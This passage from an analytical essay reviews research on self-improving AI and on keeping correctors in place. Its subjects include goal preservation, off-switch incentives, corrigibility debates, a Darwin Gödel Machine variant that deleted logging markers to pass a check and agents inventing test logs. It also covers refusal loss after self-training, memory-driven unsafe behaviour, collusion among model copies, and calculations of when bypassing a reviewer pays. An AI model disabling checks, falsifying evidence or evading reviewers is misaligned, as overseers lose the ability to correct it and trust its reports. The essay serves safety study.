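A corrector can therefore remove a much larger share of errors than it inspects if the errors have a common cause. Here the prompts offered one obvious way to cheat, so evidence against some copied hints was also evidence against the rest. A model with hundreds of ways to satisfy a verifier would probably need far more audits. But if a system treats each correction as a special case, as Wang and colleagues fear, even an auditor who inspects every answer may remove few of the errors that later rounds would produce.

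Auditing a quarter of the answers is still a lot of work. A training run that produces a million accepted answers would need 250,000 reliable judgements. These are easy to get when a program can check every digit, but paying experts to read proofs would be very expensive. The experiment also ran its audits alongside training, so they could catch new hacks as they appeared. With a fixed set of audits, no correction would target a new hack until somebody audited the model's answers again.

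## Whether a system keeps its corrector when it rewrites itself

An auditor can catch new hacks only while the system keeps submitting to audits. A system that writes its own next version may be able to leave the audit out of it. Whether it does depends on what it can change and what it gains from the change. The gains differ sharply between removing checks on its skill and removing checks on its aims.

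### What a check is worth to the system

Suppose the record-copying agent is rewriting its release script and can keep or drop a check on each release. The check has a 5% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a gain of 20, so on average it prevents a loss of 5 and blocks a gain of 2. If the losses come from garbled dates, the agent also counts them as losses, so it has a good reason to keep the check, which leaves it better off by 3 on average.

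If the losses come from records copied out of locked files, the people who run the system still count each one as a loss of 100, but the agent may not. If it doesn't, it no longer counts the check's benefit of 5, only its drawback of 2. If the agent counts each copied record as a gain of 30, the drawback grows by 1.5. Either way, the agent now has a reason to drop the check, even though the check works as well as before.

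In general, an agent gains from a check if qL > rG, where q is the chance that the check prevents a loss of size L, and r is the chance that it blocks a gain of size G. All four numbers are the agent's own estimates, so the agent may set L to zero for an error that people consider serious.

A developer could have one gate check for both kinds of error, so that the agent can't drop one check without the other. With the numbers above, the joint gate is worth 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 to the agent, so the agent keeps it. But this works only while the agent makes enough mistakes of skill. If practice cuts its chance of a serious date error from 5% to 3%, the joint gate is worth −0.5, so the agent would drop it. A capable agent could also write its own date check and drop the joint gate.

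None of this requires an agent that deliberates. If a search procedure generates many variants of a program and keeps those with the highest scores, it will tend to keep variants that happen to lack a check that would lower their scores.

### Which agents preserve their goals

According to an old argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent will protect its goals from change because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. The agents in the paper can rewrite their policy, which determines what they do, or their utility function, which scores how well things have gone.

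The answer depends on how the agent values the future. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now. After the change it would win only 5%, because every move would seem equally good to it. (The percentages are only for illustration.) Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

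| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of making the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and keep its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't take into account that a modification will alter its later behaviour, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't change its goal.

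Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. At each step, a new policy that would act worse in some possible situation has a lower expected value than the current one, so an optimal agent will not adopt it. The agent therefore needs no penalty for modifying itself, which is useful because a penalty might also discourage harmless changes such as faster code.

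The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each modification will do. Systems that test their changes lack that knowledge, so they can lose a goal they would have preferred to keep. The theorem also applies to bad goals as well as good ones. A realistic record-copying agent would keep its date check, because a version that garbles dates does worse by its present standard. By the same standard, it would resist an update that made it respect the locks, because it would then copy fewer records.

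Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a related one. If a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, the agent will try to stop the learning. It judges the future by its current utility function, and a future self with a different one will do worse by that measure. Developers may avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal, "do what these people want", and letting only its beliefs about their wishes change. Learning then helps the agent achieve its goal, and correction can too.

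### Indifference to the off switch

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how to alter a utility function so that an agent would allow a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this approach at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

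Indifference works by compensation. Let U_N be the agent's utility in normal operation and U_S its utility for shutting down. If somebody presses the switch, the agent receives

U_S + (E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press])

where E stands for the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. The average of this expression is E[U_N | no press], so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the switch. It gains nothing by preventing a press.

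The agent also gains nothing by making sure that a press of the switch will work, and this becomes a problem when it builds a successor. Suppose normal operation is worth 50, but giving the successor a working switch lowers that value by 1. The agent expects 49 from a successor with a working switch and 50 from one that ignores the switch, whether or not the switch is pressed, because the compensation covers any difference. The successor's behavior after a press doesn't affect this calculation, so even a trivial gain is enough for the agent to choose the successor that ignores the switch.

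### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a robot to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot can take an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines U and only the human knows the result.

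Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

If the human allows exactly the good actions, Δ is the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the action is good and the expected loss from cases where it is bad. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting at once. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would give it none, so a robot that treated the human's decision as random would have no reason to wait.

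For example, suppose the record-copying agent believes with probability p that customers want it to open the locked files. Opening them is worth 10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. The table compares acting at once with waiting for a perfect reviewer, and with waiting for one who stops every bad action but also refuses 10% of good ones:

| Agent's confidence p | Act at once | Wait for a perfect reviewer | Wait for a reviewer who refuses 10% of good actions |
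|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

When the agent is uncertain, keeping a check has a benefit that was missing from the earlier calculation. The agent wants what the customers want, so it counts an unwanted intrusion as a loss and benefits from a check that prevents one. But this benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. With the imperfect reviewer, the agent stops waiting once p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

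Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions follow the action's real value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the overrides were unrelated to that value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, since the car knows roughly what to do and the toddler's decisions carry little information.

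Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making the agent very uncertain about people's wishes makes it less useful to them, because it ignores good evidence about what they want. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. That is discouraging for systems whose range of actions keeps growing, though the simulations were of a very simple, one-step game.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A system that can read everything its customers have written has many other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

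### Does the reason fade?

An agent that has correctly learned what people want may not need their correction, and they might even prefer that it overrule a mistaken reviewer. The danger comes from an agent that is confident but wrong about what they want. Critics call the general problem "fully updated deference". Once an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

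In the comments on a 2025 post, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, one commenter argued that an agent that updates its beliefs properly never becomes impossible to correct. People would change even their firmest beliefs if the sun failed to rise in the east for several days. Similarly, if an agent received evidence of human disapproval that its theory had given a one-in-a-billion chance, it should conclude that the theory was missing something. The post's author replied that a corrigible system has to stay correctable even if its designers have made mistakes, and that deference that ends after enough updates does not meet that condition.

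The table's imperfect reviewer illustrates both positions. A refusal is ten times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good, so one refusal lowers the agent's confidence from 99% to about 91%. That is below the 95% threshold, so the agent would start waiting again. Nine independent refusals would be a billion times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good. But at 99% the agent has already stopped waiting, so it never sees the refusal that would have made it wait again. Customers may complain, but only after the files are open.

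The commenter's argument also assumes that the agent interprets the evidence correctly. If a design mistake makes it read every privacy complaint as a complaint about slow service, it will respond to further complaints by speeding up the service. More evidence corrects a mistaken belief, but it may not correct a mistake in how the agent infers what people want from that evidence. The designers would need another way to correct that mistake, and an agent that saw no fault in its own reasoning would have little reason to keep one available.

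### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a more hopeful argument, which the post quotes at length. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately still knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. It will therefore help improve it, and will build successors that share the overseer's preferences more closely. Christiano writes, "Corrigible systems want to design more corrigible and more capable successors." If he is right, developers only need to start close enough, inside what he calls a basin of attraction.

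Christiano's agent goes further than the robot in the off-switch game, which merely accepts correction. It would repair its own corrigibility by adding the missing switch to its successor, because it knows the overseer would want one. The researcher Max Harms expects a similar basin around agents whose goal is to empower the people in charge of them. Such an agent would help its developers remove its flaws rather than protect them.

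The post objects that developers can repair only the flaws that they or the system can find. It compares them to shipbuilders who use a lake to test a ship meant for ocean storms. The builders will soon fix every leak that appears on the lake, but more lake tests won't show them how the ship will handle a storm. For that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The ocean stands for the period after a self-improving system has carried out many research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought at length about why it does what it does.

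One of the post's examples is an agent that behaves well because it consults an imagined overseer, but only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more. While the agent is weak, it consults the overseer constantly, so it passes every test and the habit looks fine. As it learns more, it consults the overseer less, and eventually not at all.

Repairs can also hide flaws. The usual way to remove a bad behaviour from a language model is to train it on examples of that behaviour, but this may only teach the model to pass the test. Suppose a system has ten flaws and the tests reveal eight. If two of the eight repairs are superficial, the system will pass every test but still have four flaws. The developers will also have lost the evidence of the two flaws they only superficially repaired.

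Reading a model's written reasoning could provide more evidence, but according to the post, this will probably help only for a while. A system may not think about a goal until the goal becomes achievable, so developers would have nothing to read in advance. If worrying thoughts appear, developers are likely to retrain the system until the thoughts stop, and may not be able to tell whether they have removed the cause.

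In the replies, one reader asked why a system could not start to change and report it while it still wants to help. The post's author answered that many such changes are sudden, and that people often stop endorsing a habit as soon as they notice it works against them. The reader pointed out that people usually keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with doubts they could mention to somebody. The author accepted the comparison with religion and agreed that an agent might well report a gradual change, such as realising that its overseer now knows less than it does.

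This exchange seems to identify the most important disagreement. Christiano's argument works for flaws that become visible while the system is still disposed to correct them, but not for flaws that appear only after it has lost that disposition, or that neither the system nor its developers can recognise. There is hardly any evidence on how many dangerous flaws fall into each group.

The post nevertheless concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost certain to fail. It bases this on an exercise in which one imagines designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later. The exercise is good at showing that such designs are possible. It is much weaker as a way of estimating how often training would produce them, and the post concedes that a deliberate search for flaws can exaggerate the risk. Another reader suggested that the ocean may turn out to be much like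 the lake, in which case a ship built with a large safety margin would survive. (The same reader doubted that this was so for AI.)

Even a system that is willing to be corrected may be unable to predict what an upgrade will do to it. *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?*, a 2022 post, points out that new abilities bring a system into situations that neither it nor its overseers could have examined beforehand. For example, a system that learns to break encryption will be able to read material that nobody could have used to test it. The post recommends trying the upgraded system in an isolated environment first, but such a trial can include only situations that somebody can already construct. The system therefore also needs a corrector that is still in place after the upgrade, when evidence of the upgrade's effects becomes available.

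### Would a capable system want a successor?

Christiano's agent is eager to build better successors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most capable systems would prefer not to build them. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act. The usual reasons people might fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI considering building one. Its successor might have different goals, and might compete with it for resources or destroy it.

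A system that copies its goal into its successor may still end up with a competitor. If the first system's reward counts only the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that reward counts only its own. A shared reward doesn't solve the problem either, because a system may learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. Salib imagines a system trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal. Its more capable successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would do better on the original reward, but the first system would consider it a failure because it doesn't value bending metal. The first system can't easily copy its real goal either, since that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

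Salib then asks in what order a system would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. A system that recognises the risk before it can align a successor will stop improving itself until it has solved alignment, while one that can already align successors has no reason to stop. Salib expects most systems to recognise the risk first, because solving alignment requires understanding what could go wrong. He predicts that progress would pause at around human level if the decision were left to the AI systems.

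The argument assumes that a system has lasting goals and some choice about whether to improve. A coding agent whose goals end with the current task has none that a successor could threaten. And in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the surrounding software starts each round of modification regardless of what the agent prefers. Even a system that meets both conditions might refuse to build a radically different successor but accept a hundred slight revisions that each seem safe and together change it just as much.

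If Salib is right, the consequences for correction are mixed. A system that treats its successors as a threat has a strong reason to check them carefully and keep a way of stopping them. But it would check them against its own goals. The metal-bending system would reject a successor whose goal was to make paper clips in whatever way its owners preferred. The system would keep its corrector, but the corrector would protect the system's original, mistaken goal.

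### Judging a new standard by the old one

The same difficulty arises inside a single system when it revises its own standard of judgement. Suppose the record-copying agent scores itself by the number of records it copies, and there are 100 in tonight's files, 5 of them locked. Someone proposes a new standard that subtracts 10 points for each locked record copied, without giving any credit for it. The agent can compare what it would do under each standard:

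| Behaviour | Score by the old standard | Score by the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all 100 records | 100 | 45 |
| Copy only the 95 unlocked records | 95 | 95 |

Each standard gives a higher score to the behaviour it would produce, so an agent that starts with either the old or the new standard will reject the other. More skill at calculating the scores doesn't help, because both rows are already correct.

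This is the evaluative lock. Koch describes three ways a standard can still change, though none of them escapes the lock. The environment may reshape the standard without any explicit decision. A system may commit itself to an experience that it knows will change its standards in ways it can't fully foresee, as people do when they make certain life choices. An artificial system may also try out the new standard on an isolated copy of itself and judge the results from its original point of view.

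The trial on a copy is the most useful of the three for a developer, because people can also look at the results. They might see that the copy leaves five records behind, all belonging to customers who have withdrawn consent. Under the agent's old standard, this is only a loss of five points, but the people know why those records matter.

A standard that refers to something outside itself is easier to correct. An agent told to "maximise the number of records" has no reason to accept the new rule, whereas one told to "copy the records that customers want copied" has a reason as soon as it learns about the withdrawn consent. The second agent still judges the rule by its old standard, but that standard allows for errors in its own details. Hadfield-Menell's robot and Christiano's agent share this advantage, which depends on the system still treating "what customers want" as a fact to find out,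 and not as another name for its current score.

### An agent that disabled a check

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a system disabling one of its checks in practice. The machine's coding agents sometimes invented tool use. For example, an agent would report that it had run a set of tests and write a convincing log of the results, although no tests had run. In a separate experiment, the developers set the machine to rewrite its agents so that this happened less often.

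To measure progress, the developers used a check that found messages about tool use by looking for special markers in the agents' logs, then compared those messages with the tools that had run. One variant got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The underlying fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it. The developers discovered this by reading the variant's code, and they could trace where the change came from because the machine's archive records each variant's ancestry.

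The scoring program was outside the agent, and its scores still determined which variants did well. But it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code. The rewrite left this corrector in place but removed the evidence it needed.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not rule out an agent that keeps its utility function unchanged but tampers with the information the function evaluates. They note that their realistic chess agent will not change its utility function, but might alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

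The case shows that an instruction to leave a check alone is weak protection when breaking the check raises the score. It is not evidence that capable agents will generally try to escape correction, and one variant's edit is little evidence of intention. A search that tries many edits and rewards high scores can find this one without any agent having an aim that conflicts with its developers'.

Two simple precautions would probably have caught the change automatically. The scoring program could have treated a log without markers as a failure, since an agent that uses tools should produce some. It could also have inserted a few invented tool calls and confirmed that the check found them. The developers caught a fault they had not anticipated by reading the code, but this takes far more time and depends on someone being able to follow the code.

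### Keeping the corrector out of reach

The obvious response is to run the corrector where the system can't modify it. The Darwin Gödel Machine case supports this but also shows that the location of the scoring program is only part of the matter. An outside auditor of the record-copying agent would need control over at least four things:

- **The evidence.** The auditor runs each new version on its own machine and records which files the program opens, instead of relying on the program's log.
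- **The verdict.** The scoring program and its test cases are on a machine to which the agent has no access.
- **The release.** The database accepts records only from versions that the auditor has signed, so rewriting the release script achieves nothing.
- **The way back.** The auditor keeps copies of earlier versions and can restore one without the agent's help.

If the agent controls any one of these, it may be able to make the other three useless. Guo and colleagues' sealed audit had all four in its Atari experiments, where the researchers ran the games themselves. Outside a laboratory, evidence is likely to be the hardest to secure, because an auditor watching from outside can see which files a program opens but not why it opens them.

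Distance makes correction harder to avoid, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept correction. How much it helps depends on how far the agent's aims differ from the auditor's. Suppose the 99% confident agent in the off-switch example tries to get around the reviewer, and that failure leads to a shutdown worth 0. Waiting is worth 8.91 and a successful bypass 9.7, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92%. Even a mediocre barrier will deter this agent, because it usually gets what it wants by waiting.

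An agent might instead value opening the locked files at 10 regardless of what customers want, while its reviewer allows it only 5% of the time. Waiting for the reviewer is then worth 0.5, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5%. Barriers deter an agent least when its aims are furthest from the reviewer's. To deter such an agent, a barrier has to work almost every time, and the agent's chance of getting past it will tend to rise as its capability grows.

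An outside corrector, such as an auditor, can still be influenced through what it examines. If the auditor is a language model, comments in the agent's code can contain instructions to it. A human auditor may be persuaded by an explanation from the agent that is wrong. An auditor can reduce this risk by ignoring explanations and looking only at behaviour, but it gives up information that might reveal an error in the agent's aims.

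The boundary between what the agent can and cannot change can also shift. A company might begin with an agent that maintains one program, and later let it maintain the servers, including the one that runs the audit. The auditor is then within the agent's reach, even though nobody has moved it. Developers would have to recheck the boundary each time they gave the agent a new permission.

Research on self-improvement has produced little evidence about systems with no outside corrector, and much more about systems that people can still correct. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey concerns improvement against an external evaluator, usually with people auditing the outcome. Few systems run without human review in any part of the field they cover, including work on systems that rewrite their own evaluators.

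The case for placing the corrector outside the agent is still strong, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goals, its uncertainty or its willingness to repair itself. Those are all hard to verify, whereas a developer can test directly whether the agent can write to the auditor's machine. The main drawback is that when the agent's work changes, someone else has to understand the new work well enough to update the auditor. If the auditor's staff don't have time and ask the agent to write the update, the agent is again writing the tests for its own changes, even though it can't access the machine that runs them.

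## How language models drift when they improve without correction

A language model that picks its own training data is much like an agent that writes its own audit. Researchers have tracked such models, and agents that learn from their own experience, over a few rounds of change. Some experiments measure whether these systems solve fewer problems, and others measure whether they lose safety behaviours, such as refusing to write malicious software.

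The experiments also differ in whether they compare a system that has a corrector with a copy whose corrector was removed. That comparison measures the corrector's effect. Without it, a decline shows that the system drifted, but not that a corrector would have prevented the drift.

### Training on self-reviewed code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared models with and without a corrector. Four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, went through five rounds of training on their own programs. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the next model trained on those.

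One of the three conditions had no review. In another, an outside gate accepted programs that Python could compile, or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. In the third, the model reviewed its own work. It wrote 20,000 programs and kept either the quarter it found most predictable or the quarter it rated closest to "good" rather than "bad".

| Model | Before | No review | Outside gate | Self-review |
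|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Each cell gives the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt in two sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each type of gate, the table shows the version with the best final score on HumanEval+.

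Every model ended far below its starting point in every condition. The results are poor support for Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training of this kind requires verification from outside the model. Self-review scored higher than the outside gate on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and on MBPP+ each scored higher for two models. For StarCoder2 and Code Llama, the best MBPP+ score came with no review.

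The outside gates probably did badly because none of them checked whether programs gave the right answers. In the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs that passed the compile check also ran, compared with 33.4% with no review, but the model still lost about three quarters of its original HumanEval+ score. Some of self-review's advantage may come from having more programs to choose from, since the compile check needed only about 5,600 candidates to find 5,000 that passed.

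Song and colleagues also prove how self-review can become worthless. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The next model then trains on programs with the distribution

q(c) = p(c)r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If r(c) is the same for everything the model is likely to write, it equals Z and cancels, leaving q(c) = p(c). The gate has become a rubber stamp, and training with it is identical to training without review.

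This doesn't quite describe the experiment, in which self-review always rejected three quarters of the programs. A review that rejects a fixed share can stop selecting for correctness and still narrow the training data towards whatever the model rates highly. In the last round, only 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder approved would run, which is no better than the rate with no review.

None of the five main conditions used fresh human code, so the experiment can't separate the harm of training on data the model wrote from the harm of training for thousands of steps on a small set of programs.

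### Better at the task, less likely to refuse

The code models had no good test of their skill. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied systems that mostly did have one, and measured what happened to their safety behaviour. They took published methods of self-improvement and tested each system before and after:

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
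| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, a 7B model that operates a computer | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

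In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them, while a program runs the code to check the answers. This process corrects coding mistakes quickly and reliably, but it never rewards a refusal. Shao and colleagues trained two of these models for 200 steps, testing them every ten. The models gradually became less safe, even though the problems they set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful.

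SEAgent trains on exercises it builds from its recent failures. Before this training, it refused a request to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it tried to comply. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHA tests.

AFlow leaves a model's weights and memory unchanged and searches for a better way to organise calls to it. Over 20 iterations, it scored candidate workflows on programming problems. The winning workflow wrote three answers and chose among them. This selection step corrected coding errors, but it also tended to pick the more complete answer, which for a malware request was the one with working malicious code.

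These comparisons lack a copy of each model that received the same amount of training on other material. This gap is serious because harmless training can also weaken refusals. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Some of the decline in Absolute Zero and SEAgent may therefore come from further training of any kind. Further training can't explain the memory and workflow results, because the weights stayed the same in those cases.

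Shao and colleagues studied self-improvement that never included a safety corrector, and they tried repairs after it had finished. A short period of safety training raised the safe response rate of the first model in the table from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 70% of its loss. A safety instruction in AFlow's selection step raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%. Neither result shows how well a safety check in every round would have worked.

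They also tested agents that write or import tools. In 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task where careless use of the tool could do damage. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. This is weaker evidence of drift because there was no comparison to agents that started the second task afresh, so it is unclear how much the stored tools contributed.

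For imported tools, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of these projects. When the prompt told it to assess their safety and refuse unsafe ones, it refused 69.0%. The model had much of the skill to detect the problem, but the original procedure didn't call on it. (Every project in the test was malicious, so the instruction may also have made the agent refuse more of the safe ones.)

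### Learning the wrong lesson from experience

The largest model in the table, with 480 billion parameters, drifted without any change to its weights. Over three rounds of software tasks, SE-Agent summarised what had worked and added these notes to the model's prompt. The notes came from ordinary programming, but the model then refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat the notes as references and decide independently brought its refusal rate back up from 54.4% to 66.9%.

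Drift through memory can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. An auditor who extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would not have expected this change.

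In a larger test, seven models did nothing unsafe in 40 service, sales, medical and financial cases when they had no memory. When given memories of past successes, they acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. The test shows how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, it doesn't measure how often agents produce such records.

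In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let agents build up a record of their decisions and rewards. For each mathematics problem, an agent could reason directly, which subtracted 0.2 units from its reward, or use a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agent worked through up to five easy problems, which rarely require the tool, before the hard ones.

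One version of Qwen3-4B had learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. After five easy problems, the share of hard problems on which it used the tool fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The version without this training used the tool less to begin with, and its accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

The agent earned less reward after it began using the tool less, although Han and colleagues interpret this change as a shift from aligned to self-interested behaviour. Using the tool reduces the reward by 0.5 units, so it is worthwhile on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. By using it less, the agent avoided about 0.20 units of deductions per hard problem but lost about 0.70 units in rewards. All four models in the test had a net loss, so the change reflects a lack of skill.

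Their experiment on collusion is closer to an error of aim. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough copies joined and shrank by 20% otherwise. The capital of copies that stayed out didn't change. Colluding therefore raises capital on average if the chance of success is above one half. When four colluders were enough, one method of training against collusion cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and another cut it to 35.7%.

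That protection weakened over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough to succeed. When success required six or eight, collusion declined instead, often almost to zero. Failure corrected the behaviour without anyone having designed it to, but only while the behaviour was unprofitable. This makes it a poor substitute for correction based on whether the behaviour is wanted.

Experience doesn't always weaken earlier training. In a third experiment, groups of agents bargained over a value for six rounds, some trying to raise it and others to lower it. Agents trained for these roles committed few violations throughout, while untrained agents increasingly moved the value in the wrong direction. This kind of drift is also easy to reverse because the weights never change. Deleting the record restores the original behaviour, though it also deletes anything useful the agent has learned.

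### Does isolation make drift inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* and claim that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at the same time. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents at round t, and let π* be the distribution of outputs that would meet human safety standards. The society is isolated if its next state depends on π* only through its current state:

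P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ)

Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. It follows that

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the agents' state reveals about the safety standard. An isolated society thus cannot learn anything new about that standard, and cannot recover what it has forgotten.

The two sides of the inequality are equal if the agents preserve a perfect copy of their rules, so it doesn't show that the society must forget anything. Wang and colleagues therefore add an argument about sampling. The agents train on a finite number of their own outputs, and training doesn't reinforce behaviour that is missing from the sample. If one output in 10,000 is a refusal to help with a weapon, a sample of 5,000 outputs will contain no such refusal about 61% of the time.

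A model could plausibly lose rare but important behaviour this way. But training on other outputs doesn't necessarily erase a refusal, and a frozen safety filter could keep supplying examples. The isolation condition allows such a filter if it is part of the system from the start. The stronger argument against isolation is that people's standards have to cover new situations, and a frozen filter can't learn how to apply them there.

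Wang and colleagues also describe agents on Moltbook endorsing one another's false claims, gradually abandoning safety rules and falling into repetitive exchanges. This fits the theory, but observing one community can't show whether outside correction would have prevented the failures.

### A single index of drift

To correct drift during self-improvement, a developer needs to measure it as it happens. *SAHOO* proposes a Goal Drift Index with four weighted components: changes in meaning (0.38), in the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), in structure and format (0.21), and in vocabulary (0.12). The weights come from a regression on examples that people had judged for drift. The system stops if the index exceeds a threshold of 0.44 or if another safeguard detects a problem.

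The researchers ran Qwen3-8B for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but only 3.8% in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the safety constraints came from the truthfulness tasks. In 91 of these the model made something up, and in 48 it was overconfident. The programming constraints included valid syntax and permitted imports, which are much easier to check than whether a claim is true.

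The calibration is a weak point. It used 18 tasks for three cycles each, and the resulting 54 observations are not independent because each task contributes three. A failure that occurs in 15% of tasks has about a 5% chance of appearing in none of the 18. Three cycles are also too few. Among the tasks that failed to converge, the index crossed its threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, which is beyond the range of the calibration data.

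*SAHOO* describes the average drift as well below the threshold, but in programming the threshold was only one standard deviation above the average (0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.12). The paper also gives conflicting figures for the number of calibration tasks (6 and 18) and the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and 91.5%). All the reported runs had the safeguards switched on, so they don't show how much drift the safeguards prevented.

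Even a perfectly calibrated index of this type would measure change rather than harm. The index could be high if the record-copying agent rewrote its whole program to handle dates properly, but a one-line edit that opens the locked files would barely alter the program's vocabulary or structure. Such an edit might raise the index by changing the output, but only if the test files included locked records.

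### Comparing a model with its earlier self

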